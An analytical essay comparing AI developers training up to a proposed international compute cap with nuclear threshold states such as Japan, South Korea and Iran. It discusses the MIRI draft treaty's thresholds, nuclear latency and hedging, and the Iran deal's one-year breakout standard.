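# AI developers at a training-compute cap as threshold states: the comparison with nuclear latency

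## Compute caps, nuclear fuel and the question of breakout

A compute cap is an agreed limit on any single AI model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Several groups have proposed an international cap to slow or halt the development of AI systems that people could not control. No such cap exists, and the political prospects are poor. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that US President Donald Trump had rejected the AI industry's proposal for a slowdown, saying America must stay ahead of China. The executive behind the proposal conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable.

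If states agreed on a cap anyway, every state or firm that trained models right up to it (a ceiling-level developer) would still have the chips, staff and methods that got it there, and could use them to go further if the agreement failed. Its position would resemble that of a threshold state in nuclear policy. A threshold state could acquire a forbidden or renounced capability soon after deciding to, and the usual example is Japan, which could build a nuclear bomb but never has. Arms-control specialists use the term breakout for when a state leaves or breaks a limit to reach the capability before others can respond. Breakout time is the time between deciding to acquire the capability and having it. Governments have worried about nuclear breakout for decades, and the designers of an AI agreement may be able to learn from that experience.

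### Why limit training compute

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly until the model does well on its training data. Each adjustment takes many small calculations, which developers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, distinguish FLOP from FLOPS, operations per second, which measure how fast a chip or a cluster of chips works. A compute cap limits FLOP, which are like the distance a car has covered, while FLOPS are like its speed.

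Developers have increased training compute because bigger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used roughly 5×10^26 FLOP, a 5 followed by 26 zeros.

Treaty drafters want to limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and a test afterwards comes late if the worry is that the model exists at all. A developer can, however, estimate compute before the run starts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses compute as "an available proxy". The paper is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit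 that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

Compute becomes a less reliable proxy for capability as training methods improve, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would fit under a limit of 10^24 in a little over two years. Progress can also be sudden. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold by itself. A fixed cap on compute would therefore let capability rise, which is why the MIRI draft also restricts research into more efficient training and lets a technical body revise the thresholds.

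### What the MIRI draft forbids and permits

The draft sorts training runs by size:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Post-training, which means further training of a model that already exists, may not exceed 10^23 FLOP. Any training of a model older than the agreement falls under this rule.
- Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must report the code, the data and the expected compute in advance, use only methods from an approved list, and obtain written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
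- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers may do as they like, so long as they stay clear of restricted research.

The technical body could grant exceptions, even above the top limit, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. People could also keep using existing models, many of which are larger than any the draft would let a developer train. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, and Grok 4 was trained with about 500 times that amount. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025. At these numbers, the leading developers would have to reduce their training runs to the ceiling, while others might not have reached it yet. Both would count as ceiling-level developers for new training, but the leaders would already have experience training much larger models.

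Verification depends on monitoring the chips. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is computing hardware equal in performance to one Nvidia H100 chip. Scher and colleagues chose that size by working out how long a small cluster would need to reach a given amount of training compute. Running at half their peak speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so someone hiding a few chips in an office could do little harm.

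A data centre with ten thousand H100s running at the same efficiency would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day. This estimate extrapolates from the draft's numbers and ignores the losses from coordinating so many chips. Because the owner's hardware could exceed the cap within a week, the cap depends on law and inspection.

### Why fuel is the hard part of a bomb

Nuclear weapons also have a bottleneck, which is the nuclear material. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), written for the US Congress, divides making a weapon into three stages: producing the material, building a device around it, and fitting the device to an aircraft or missile. The first stage is the most difficult. The basic principles of bomb design have been widely known for decades, and a competent designer could be confident, without a nuclear test, that a simple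 fission weapon would work.

The material has to be fissile, meaning its atoms can split and set off further splitting in a chain reaction. One of the two main ways to get it is to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment is slow and expensive because the two isotopes are chemically almost the same. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent, and weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to 90 percent or more.

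The other route is plutonium, which forms inside a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant then separates it from the spent fuel. Separation is chemically easier than enrichment, because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats as little as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity".

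Both kinds of plant have ordinary civilian uses, which is why the technology is called dual-use. Enrichment plants make fuel for power stations, and some countries reprocess spent fuel to burn the plutonium in reactors again. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that many commercial enrichment plants, if reconfigured, could make enough highly enriched uranium for hundreds of weapons a year or more. Older gaseous diffusion plants would take a very long time to convert, but gas centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas, could in theory be converted more easily. A stock of reactor fuel also gives a state a head start, because feeding it into a plant in place of natural uranium can more than double the plant's output of weapons-grade material.

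### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows

States have lived with this overlap under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and now has 191 parties. The treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards (material accounting, surveillance and inspection) on all its peaceful nuclear work. In return, the five promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

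All members keep what Article IV calls an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The scope of that right is disputed. The treaty does not name enrichment or reprocessing, and it sets no limit on how much material a state may hold under inspection. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) reads the article as covering "a full national nuclear fuel cycle", and complains that a group of states has obstructed parts of it for decades.

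If the NPT is read as letting members run such plants, a state can come close to a bomb without breaking a rule. The Office of Technology Assessment saw it as a basic limitation of safeguards that a member could stockpile nuclear material under inspection, withdraw, and then declare the material no longer subject to inspection. Article X requires only three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that have put the country's supreme interests at risk. MIRI modelled parts of its draft AI agreement on the NPT but made withdrawal harder. A state would have to give twelve months' notice, during which the other parties could make sure it did not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence.

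### Letting late entrants rise to the ceiling

The online essay *AI breakout time*, published in September 2026, describes two ways an AI agreement could freeze development at the existing frontier. Governments could hold each company at the level it has already reached, or let the laggards catch up with the leader and then stop everyone there. The first option would draw a dividing line somewhat like the NPT's, because what each company may have would depend on what it had already achieved.

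One ceiling for everybody is fairer on its face. It is also easier to join, since a country now behind would not have to sign away the chance of drawing level. The MIRI draft leans this way. Its thresholds are the same for every party, and chip sales between parties carry a presumption of approval. (The equality has limits, because an American or a Chinese inspector could block any larger run anywhere.)

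The price may be a larger number of parties able to exceed the cap. Today the United States and China lead AI development by a wide margin. If ten states climbed to the ceiling, ten states would have some capacity to go past it. The literature contains pieces of this worry more than a worked-out argument, but assembled from those pieces it has four premises:

1. Ceiling-level developers could go beyond the cap quickly.
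2. The more ceiling-level developers there are, the likelier the agreement is to collapse.
3. The more of them there are, the worse a collapse would be.
4. The record of nuclear threshold states is evidence about how AI developers at a cap would fare.

If the premises about AI all hold, letting others catch up makes a collapse both more likely and more damaging, and the benefits of wider membership would have to outweigh that added risk. The nuclear premise provides evidence for judging the others.

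Scher and colleagues raise the risk of a quick breakout as an objection to their own plan. Because AI chips would still exist, a country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence before anyone could stop it. If the chips and the factories that make them were gone, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They leave the chips in place so that people can go on using existing AI, and rely on verification and enforcement to manage the risk. *AI breakout time* adds that AI models help researchers build better ones. On that view, going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to a dangerous system takes less time than going from 60 to 80, so a higher ceiling means a shorter breakout time.

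More parties make collapse more likely, partly because any one of them could break out. If each of *n* parties has a probability *p* of breaking out in a given year, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an invented *p* of 2 percent, that chance is about 4 percent for two parties and 18 percent for ten. Real decisions would not be independent. One party's breakout might set off others, or the prospect of many angry rivals might deter them all.

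A further reason is how evenly matched the parties are. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower, and examines the response window, the time in which other parties can still respond effectively to a breakout. In the paper's illustrative example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The window also narrows as the pause goes on, because both sides keep adding chips. The model includes only two countries, so extending the result to ten is an inference, though a natural one.

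The claim about severity is that a failed agreement is more dangerous when more developers are at the compute cap, because more of them can start racing. With ten developers at the cap instead of two, up to ten can race, all from nearly the same starting point, and a developer with little or no lead has little time to spend on safety. Scher and colleagues hold that a breakout to superintelligence "by anyone, anywhere" must not happen even once, and on that view every additional racer adds another chance of catastrophe.

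No state has ever trained AI under an international cap, so the nuclear record has to stand in for direct experience. Several states have stayed within reach of a bomb for decades, and their neighbours and allies have had to decide how to respond. Writers on AI already draw on that history. *AI breakout time* takes its central idea from the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb, and treats advanced chips as the counterpart of enriched uranium, the scarce material that can be controlled. But a similarity between the materials does not show that the states holding them are similar. The nuclear record is evidence about AI developers only if they share the features that made nuclear threshold states dangerous or kept them from being so.

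## Latency and hedging: Japan's nuclear option

Some states came close to the nuclear threshold because they wanted the option of a bomb, while others acquired that option as a by-product of making fuel for power stations. Any lesson for AI depends on which kind of state the evidence comes from, so it helps to distinguish the capacity to build a weapon, the intention to keep that capacity, and the decision to build. Writers often conflate the three, especially when discussing Japan.

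### Capacity, intention and decision

Nuclear latency is the capacity to build nuclear weapons without having built them. *Exploring Nuclear Latency* (Pilat 2014), a report on a workshop in Washington, lists its ingredients as technology, facilities, materials and expertise, including know-how gained only by doing the work. The participants recognised that a state's intentions cannot be inferred from its latency alone. A country that enriches uranium for its reactors gains some latency even if its officials have never considered building a bomb.

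Unlike latency alone, hedging is intentional. Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002) defines it as a national strategy of keeping, or at least seeming to keep, a workable option to acquire nuclear weapons within several weeks to a few years, using the country's own technical capacity. The strategy lies between pursuing a bomb and giving up the effort. Levite used it to help explain why forecasts from the 1960s of dozens of nuclear-armed states never came true.

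Under Levite's definition, a state need only appear to keep the nuclear option, so it can hedge partly through reputation, with less real capacity than its neighbours suppose. One participant in Pilat's workshop wanted a stricter test, which would also require work on weaponisation, or turning nuclear material into a usable weapon. Japan meets Levite's definition much more easily than the stricter test.

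The decision to build nuclear weapons is a political act separate from acquiring the capacity, and it can come before or after. The United States decided to build them in the 1940s and then built the plants, whereas Japan has had the plants for decades without deciding to build weapons.

A threshold state is a latent state that could have a weapon soon after deciding to build one, though there is no agreed limit on how soon. Yugoslavia once had some latency, because its laboratories could separate small amounts of plutonium, but it was too far from a bomb to be a threshold state.

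The same distinctions apply to an AI agreement, though this is an inference from the nuclear case. Permitted work alone would give a developer at the compute cap the capacity to exceed it. The developer would be hedging only if it kept chips, staff or plans in order to have that option. Evidence about states that hedged may therefore be a poor guide to developers that do not.

### Narang's three types of hedging

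Vipin Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, treated hedging as one of four ways in which states pursue the bomb. Narang's later book, *Seeking the Bomb*, splits it into three types. Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of the book, sets out the conditions that Narang thinks produce each:

- **Technical hedging.** The state faces no acute security threat. It develops useful technology and leaves the matter open, so that weapons are "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never".
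- **Insurance hedging.** The state faces an acute threat, but a great power has formally guaranteed its security. It shortens the time it would need to build a bomb and lets others know what would make it start, such as the loss of the guarantee.
- **Hard hedging.** The state faces an acute threat without a guarantee, and its politicians do not agree on building a weapon. Only that agreement is missing.

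A state moves between types when one of these conditions changes. A new threat turns a technical hedger into an insurance hedger if the state has a protector, and into a hard hedger if it has none. An insurance hedger that loses its protector's guarantee becomes a hard hedger, or starts building if its politicians already agree on getting the bomb. Narang expects a state that starts building to sprint openly, to build under the protection of a great power that needs its help, or to hide the programme. Most of the states that might still want a bomb are vulnerable to sanctions or attack, so he expects many of them to hide their programmes.

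On this account, how close a state is to a bomb depends on its alliances and domestic politics as well as its centrifuges. A security guarantee can keep a technically advanced state from building a bomb for decades, and withdrawing the guarantee can bring the state closer to one without any new equipment. Narang's main advice for outsiders is to delay weapons programmes and widen the state's domestic divisions over whether to build.

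Shaw points out that Narang studied states that had explored acquiring nuclear weapons, so the theory does not explain the majority that never did, including those that invested heavily in nuclear technology. This selection matters for anyone using the typology to predict how a whole group of capable states would behave.

### How researchers count latent states

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) presents the most widely used cross-country dataset on nuclear latency. It counts any state with at least one working enrichment or reprocessing plant as latent, whatever the plant's size or purpose. Fuhrmann and Tkach chose these plants because fissile material is the main bottleneck in building a bomb.

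Fuhrmann and Tkach began with the 69 countries that had built a research reactor, reasoning that a state without one was unlikely to build anything more difficult. They then searched trade journals, IAEA records and other open sources, and listed a plant only if they had at least two independent sources for it. The published article covers 241 plants built between 1939 and 2012. A later version, *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (Fuhrmann 2016), has 253.

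Fuhrmann and Tkach found that 31 states had the capacity at some point over seven decades, and that 10 of them went on to build nuclear weapons. In 1987, the peak year, 22 countries had plants in operation. About 40 percent of all the plants were laboratories, and the rest were split evenly between pilot and commercial plants. Roughly 60 percent of all the plants had some military use. They do not code Japan's plants as military because Japan had no active weapons programme, though they allow that it may have built them to keep the option of nuclear weapons open.

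The number of latent nuclear states depends heavily on how latency is defined. Some writers have implied that any country with a civil nuclear programme qualifies, which could mean as many as 69 countries. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, put the figure at 40 in 2004. A study that required large-scale fuel production found only five: Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands. Other political scientists scored countries on general indicators such as steel output and numbers of chemists. One of these indexes gave its highest score for 2001 to Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela, none of which could make fissile material.

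Counting plants avoids that mistake but leaves out much of what determines how close a state is to a weapon:

- Whether its scientists can design a warhead, and whether it has an aircraft or missile to carry one.
- How much fissile material it has already produced. A state with tonnes of separated plutonium in store is closer than one with an identical plant and an empty vault.
- Secret plants, which by their nature may be missing from open sources.
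- Political will, including the guarantees and domestic divisions in Narang's theory.

Leaving out the small plants would not solve the problem, since Israel and North Korea both made enough material for bombs without a commercial-scale plant. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whom Shaw quotes, concluded in 2010 that "any general measure of 'nuclear latency' is likely to be a chimera". A plant count can still show broad patterns across many countries and years, but researchers have to study each country individually to judge how near it is to a bomb.

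### How Japan kept the option open

Japan is the usual example of hedging, partly because its officials wrote down so much of their reasoning. *Japan's Nuclear Hedge* (Samuels and Schoff, 2013) covers the main events. In 1957 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi, who thought Japan would need nuclear weapons to have influence in the world, told the government's legal advisers to declare that the constitution permitted them for self-defence. Later governments have kept that interpretation.

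China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, and Eisaku Sato became prime minister the following month. Sato at first told the Americans he favoured a Japanese bomb. Some historians think he said this to get a firmer promise of protection. In 1965 he asked the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to pledge to use nuclear weapons against China in the event of war, and McNamara and President Lyndon Johnson agreed.

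Sato's government also commissioned a secret study of the nuclear option. Researchers completed it in parts between 1968 and 1970, and it became public in 1994. They examined the technical, economic, political and diplomatic aspects and advised against building a bomb. They reasoned that American protection was enough to deter an attack, while a Japanese weapons programme would probably isolate the country. Japan's densely populated cities also made it extremely vulnerable in any nuclear exchange.

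Sato announced the Three Non-Nuclear Principles in 1967: Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them onto its territory. A year later he made the principles one of four "pillars" of nuclear policy, alongside peaceful nuclear power, global disarmament and reliance on the American deterrent. As worded, the policy committed Japan to the principles only as long as the other three pillars guaranteed its security. Parliament adopted the principles by resolution in 1971 but never made them law. Sato, who privately called the principles "nonsense", won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1974.

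The clearest statement of a hedge is in a 1969 foreign ministry policy study. The study said that Japan would "keep the economic and technical potential for the production of nuclear weapons" and make sure that nobody interfered, whether or not it joined the NPT. Japan signed the treaty in 1970 and ratified it in 1976, after the United States had given Japan much more freedom to reprocess spent fuel.

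In a 1971 memo, Takuya Kubo, a senior defence official, wrote that he wanted Japan to be able to develop nuclear arms "at any time", so that its ally, the United States, would worry about proliferation and keep protecting it. He did not want Japan to build a bomb, because the country was too small and crowded to come out ahead in a nuclear exchange and its enemies would doubt that it would ever use one.

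Japan is Narang's main example of insurance hedging, and it fits the description closely. Samuels and Schoff describe a recurring pattern: Japan's surroundings grow more dangerous, its leaders mention that it could go nuclear, and the United States renews its promise to defend it. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, for example, Foreign Minister Taro Aso raised the subject of a Japanese bomb, and US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice flew to Tokyo to reaffirm the commitment. According to Narang, the United States has acknowledged this bargain too.

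### The plutonium and the Rokkasho plant

At the end of 2023 Japan owned 44.5 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to Friess, Kütt and colleagues in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*. Only 8.7 tonnes were in Japan. France held 14.1 tonnes and Britain 21.7, because Japanese utilities had sent spent fuel there for reprocessing. The total has barely changed since the end of 2011, when it was 44.3 tonnes.

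An estimate of Japan's breakout capacity should start with the 8.7 tonnes of plutonium held in Japan, since France and Britain would be unlikely to ship the rest to a country that had just announced a weapons programme. The domestic stock alone is more than 1,000 times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity. The IAEA safeguards all of it, so inspectors would probably notice if Japan diverted a useful amount.

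A weapons designer would also prefer different material. Weapon-grade plutonium usually contains more than 90 percent plutonium-239, the preferred isotope, while plutonium from the spent fuel of power reactors contains 50 to 60 percent. Friess and colleagues still consider reactor plutonium usable even in a first-generation weapon. Samuels and Schoff think using it would take Japan extra time and trouble, and that Japan would more likely enrich uranium with the centrifuges at Rokkasho, a nuclear complex in the north of the main island.

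Rokkasho also has a large reprocessing plant. Construction began in 1993, and the operator planned to complete it in 1997. In August 2024 the operator postponed completion for the 27th time, to the fiscal year ending in March 2027. As of August 2024, the plant had separated plutonium only in test runs.

Japan planned to use recovered plutonium to reduce its dependence on imported fuel. Ordinary reactors would burn some of it in mixed-oxide fuel, and fast breeder reactors would produce more fissile material than they used. The plan has fallen short of its economic and engineering goals, and plutonium accumulated because there were too few reactors to use it. The 2011 Fukushima disaster then severely set back the whole nuclear industry.

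### How long a Japanese bomb would take

Published estimates of how soon Japan could build nuclear weapons range from six months or less to at least a decade. Samuels and Schoff point out that much of the disagreement arises because some estimates are for a single bomb and others are for an arsenal able to survive a first strike, which Japan would need against China or Russia. A secret study that the government requested in 2006 considered a goal between these two. It estimated that Japan would need at least three to five years before it could begin trial production of a warhead small enough for a missile.

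Japan already has several of the necessary skills. Its researchers are strong in the physics of shock waves in heavy metals, high-speed radiography and shaping explosives, all of which also have civilian uses. Its space agency has built solid-fuel rockets, which suit missiles better than liquid-fuelled ones, and in 2011 it brought a rocket stage back through the atmosphere under control. When the government cancelled one solid-fuel rocket in 2006 to save money, some members of parliament objected that Japan might want the technology for military use.

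Japan lacks expertise in designing bombs and warheads and appears to have little experience of working plutonium metal. It has no reliable means of delivering a warhead, no system for commanding a nuclear force and nowhere to test a weapon safely. A small arsenal would be most secure at sea, but Japan would have to develop ballistic missile submarines to put it there.

Japan could plausibly build a single crude device within about a year if everything went well, but a deterrent that its generals would trust is probably many years off. Japan's neighbours would therefore see the programme coming long before it could protect the country. The common description of Japan as a screwdriver's turn from the bomb exaggerates how close it is to a weapon it could rely on.

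### Deliberate hedge or by-product of energy policy

The case for a deliberate hedge rests mainly on the papers of 1969 and 1971 and on later statements by serving and former defence ministers. In 2012, when the nuclear industry faced closure after Fukushima, the serving defence minister, Satoshi Morimoto, argued that nuclear power gave Japan a "latent deterrent" that the country should keep. Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, said that commercial reactors would let Japan produce a warhead in a short time. Samuels and Schoff add that the plutonium stock far exceeds what any plausible power programme needs, and that Japan persisted with breeder reactors long after other countries had abandoned them as too costly and dangerous.

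Statistics on other countries give this reading some indirect support. In *Hedging Our Bets*, Whitlark and Mehta (2019) found that alliances, long-running rivalries and economic capacity drive states towards latency, while energy needs generally do not. But this is an average over a few dozen countries, and Japan has a stronger case than most for making its own fuel because it has so little domestic energy.

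On the other reading, Japan pursued nuclear technology for energy independence and industrial prestige, and politicians later noticed its military value. One of Pilat's participants attributed the programme to those motives and held that Japan had never decided to build weapons. The government has not pursued hedging as a coherent national strategy, and there is a wide gap between the scientists with relevant skills and the defence planners who would need them. A government that wanted a quick route to the bomb would hardly have left four-fifths of its plutonium in Europe or tolerated three decades of delay at Rokkasho. It might also have worked discreetly on warhead design, and there is no public evidence that Japan has done so.

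Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that intelligence agencies and scholars have repeatedly read a wish for weapons into nuclear activity when there was little or no such wish, because they did not seriously consider other motives. The same caution applies to Japan. The 1969 paper was a ministry study and Kubo's memo was one official's proposal, and neither shows that the people who chose the reactors and paid for Rokkasho did so with a bomb in mind.

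The two readings are more compatible than they seem because they explain different things. Energy policy probably explains why Japan built most of the plants. Hedging helps explain why so many politicians have wanted to keep the plants and mention them when the alliance looks shaky. That behaviour makes Japan a hedger under Levite's definition, which covers the appearance of an option. There is little public evidence that Japan meets the stricter definition, which requires work towards a weapon.

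### The debate of 2025 and 2026

The argument revived on 18 December 2025, about a month into a diplomatic crisis between Japan and China, when one of the prime minister's officials said anonymously that Japan should consider getting its own nuclear weapons. The government replied that its non-nuclear policy had not changed, but did not say what would happen to the official. The *Sankei Shimbun*, a conservative newspaper, expressed support in an editorial, while China's foreign ministry called the remark a sign that Japanese militarism was returning. In January 2026 two Chinese think-tanks published reports arguing that such views were more than personal opinions.

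In 1999 Shingo Nishimura, the deputy vice-minister of defence, had to resign almost immediately after proposing a parliamentary debate on nuclear arms. The milder response to the anonymous comment in 2025 suggests that the taboo has weakened among politicians and officials, though one such comment is weak evidence of a change in policy. Opinion polls have consistently found that most of the public opposes a Japanese bomb. RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary from a research school in Singapore published in the same month as the Chinese reports, still lists Japan among the latent states that do not intend to build one.

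China's reaction also illustrates a drawback of latency. Beijing could have ignored the same remark from an official in a country without nuclear plants. Because Japan could act on the idea, rivals have reason to treat careless remarks as possible signals, whatever the speaker meant.

### The Netherlands, Germany and South Korea

The Netherlands shows that a state can have latency without hedging. It is one of the five countries that met the demanding test of large-scale fuel production, but Whitlark and Mehta list it among the few latent states that never had a weapons programme. Its centrifuges belong to Urenco, a fuel company that the British and Dutch governments own together with German utilities. A Dutch government that wanted to enrich uranium for a bomb would have to take over a plant from its partners as well as deceive or expel the inspectors. Shared ownership leaves the capacity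 in place but makes it harder for one state to use alone.

Germany also hosts a Urenco plant and shows little sign of hedging now. During the Cold War, however, West Germany's latency gave it leverage over Washington, according to Whitlark and Mehta, and it bargained hard over the terms on which it would forgo nuclear weapons. A country can therefore stop hedging and remain latent, and presumably it could start again, so a list of hedgers is accurate only for the period it describes.

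South Korea is nearly the reverse of the Netherlands. It has a large nuclear power industry but no commercial enrichment or reprocessing plant, and its leaders have talked openly about a bomb. It ran a weapons programme in the 1970s, after the United States announced troop withdrawals, and tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France until American pressure stopped the sale. In 2004 it admitted to the IAEA that its scientists had carried out undeclared experiments, including one in 2000 that enriched a fifth of a gram of uranium to as much as 77 percent. The amounts were tiny, and the IAEA's board made no formal finding that South Korea had broken its obligations.

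In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons, or ask for American ones, if the threat from North Korea grew worse. In a poll that year, more than 76 percent of South Koreans supported having their own bomb. Yoon's government then agreed not to develop one, and the United States agreed to send nuclear-armed submarines. Narang's label of insurance hedging fits this exchange well, most of which would not show up in a count of nuclear plants.

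South Korea has since pressed for its own enrichment. Under its 2015 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, it needs American consent to enrich or reprocess American-supplied material. In November 2025 the two governments published a fact sheet in which the United States backed a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea.

South Korea has real commercial reasons to build an enrichment plant. Russia has more than 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity, and RSIS reports that since the invasion of Ukraine several countries have considered making their own fuel in case supplies fail. But a plant would also give South Korea an industrial base for the nuclear option that a president has already claimed in public, and outsiders couldn't be sure which purpose came first. Its design would offer some clues. A plant that matched the needs of South Korea's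 reactors, had foreign co-owners and kept only small stocks would look much like the Dutch arrangement. A wholly national plant that produced more than the reactors could use would look more like a hedge.

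## Breakout time: the one-year standard in the Iran deal

Outsiders can estimate how quickly a country could misuse an enrichment plant, even though they often can't tell what the plant is for. Six powers made that estimate their main standard for an agreement when they negotiated with Iran over its nuclear programme. The resulting deal, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), limited Iran's enrichment so that the country would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and by 2025 Iran would have needed less than a week. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and went to war with the country in February 2026.

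### What breakout time measures

In the Iran debate, breakout time means the time required to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a fact sheet by a former senior IAEA official, uses this definition. The uranium would still be a gas at that point, and Iran would have to turn it into metal, shape the metal into a core and build the rest of the device. To have a weapon it could use, Iran would also have to fit the device to a missile.

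Analysts who chose different end points gave very different answers in the spring of 2022:

- **Zero.** Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, argued that Iran already had enough uranium, enriched to 60 percent, to fashion a nuclear explosive without enriching it further.
- **As little as one week.** A US State Department official gave this figure for one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium.
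- **About one year.** Another official gave this figure for the remaining work on the weapon itself.

The last two figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Iran could do much of the weapon work while its centrifuges were running, so the two times can't simply be added. If the two jobs run fully in parallel, the total time is whichever takes longer. When negotiators finished the deal in 2015, US intelligence estimated that each job would take about a year, so a complete weapon would also have taken about a year. By 2022 the enrichment would have taken a week, but the weapon work would still have taken a year.

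On those estimates, breakout time, the best-known number in the debate, fell by a factor of about fifty, while the time to a finished bomb barely changed. The fall still mattered because inspectors can watch enrichment at declared plants more easily than any other part of the work. A state that needs a year to enrich has to start early, in view of the inspectors, but one that needs only a week could do most of the weapon work in secret first and enrich last. Other governments might then have only days to respond.

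### Turning a year into limits

The one-year target came from an estimate of how long other governments would need to respond to a breakout. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the US National Security Council at the time, later wrote that the year was meant to leave enough time "to generate an international response". Inspectors would have to notice the breakout, governments would have to agree on what was happening, and sanctions or military preparations would then take more time. JINSA (2022), a Washington think-tank critical of the deal, judged that a breakout time below two months could make detection and an effective response difficult. By most official estimates, Iran's breakout time before the deal was two to three months.

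Breakout time depends on how much enrichment work remains and how fast a state can do it. The size and enrichment level of the existing stockpile determine the first, and the number and efficiency of the centrifuges determine the second. The White House published the main limits in April 2015, three months before the final agreement:

- **Centrifuges.** Iran would go from about 19,000 installed machines to 6,104, all of the first-generation type. Only 5,060 of them could enrich uranium for the next ten years.
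- **Stockpile.** Iran would reduce its low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300 for 15 years.
- **Enrichment level.** Iran would not enrich above 3.67 percent for at least 15 years.

The negotiators needed more than one kind of limit to reach a breakout time of one year. In a rough calculation that assumes Iran would have used every installed centrifuge, cutting the number by two-thirds would have about tripled the breakout time, from two or three months to between six and nine. The smaller and less enriched uranium stockpile had to add the remaining three to six months. Negotiators could have reached the same target with other combinations, such as more centrifuges and less uranium.

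The deal closed off the plutonium route separately. Iran agreed to redesign an unfinished reactor so that it would produce little usable plutonium, and to forgo reprocessing for 15 years.

Critics often complained that many of the limits had end dates. The main enrichment restrictions would have started to expire in January 2026, after which Iran's breakout time would have shrunk even if it had obeyed every rule. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* examined when a compliant Iran might get within about four weeks of having the material for a bomb. The Obama administration responded mainly by comparing the deal with having no deal. The White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* warned that Iran already had enough uranium and centrifuges to create eight to ten bombs, and that both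 would keep growing without a deal.

### Why the enrichment ceiling matters so much

Most of the effort in enriching uranium to the roughly 90 percent needed for a bomb comes before it reaches 20 percent, because natural uranium contains so little of the useful isotope. An enrichment ceiling of 20 percent is therefore less cautious than it sounds.

About seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, and enrichment means removing the others. In the simplified case where a plant loses none of the seven, it has to remove about 810 atoms to reach 3.67 percent, leaving 190. At 20 percent, 35 atoms are left, and at 90 percent, which is weapons grade, about eight. Going from 20 percent to weapons grade therefore means removing only about 27 more atoms.

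Real plants lose some uranium-235, and the effort is not strictly proportional to the atoms removed, but the pattern is similar. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), reaching 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. A state allowed to enrich to 20 percent can therefore do about nine-tenths of the work legally before breaking out.

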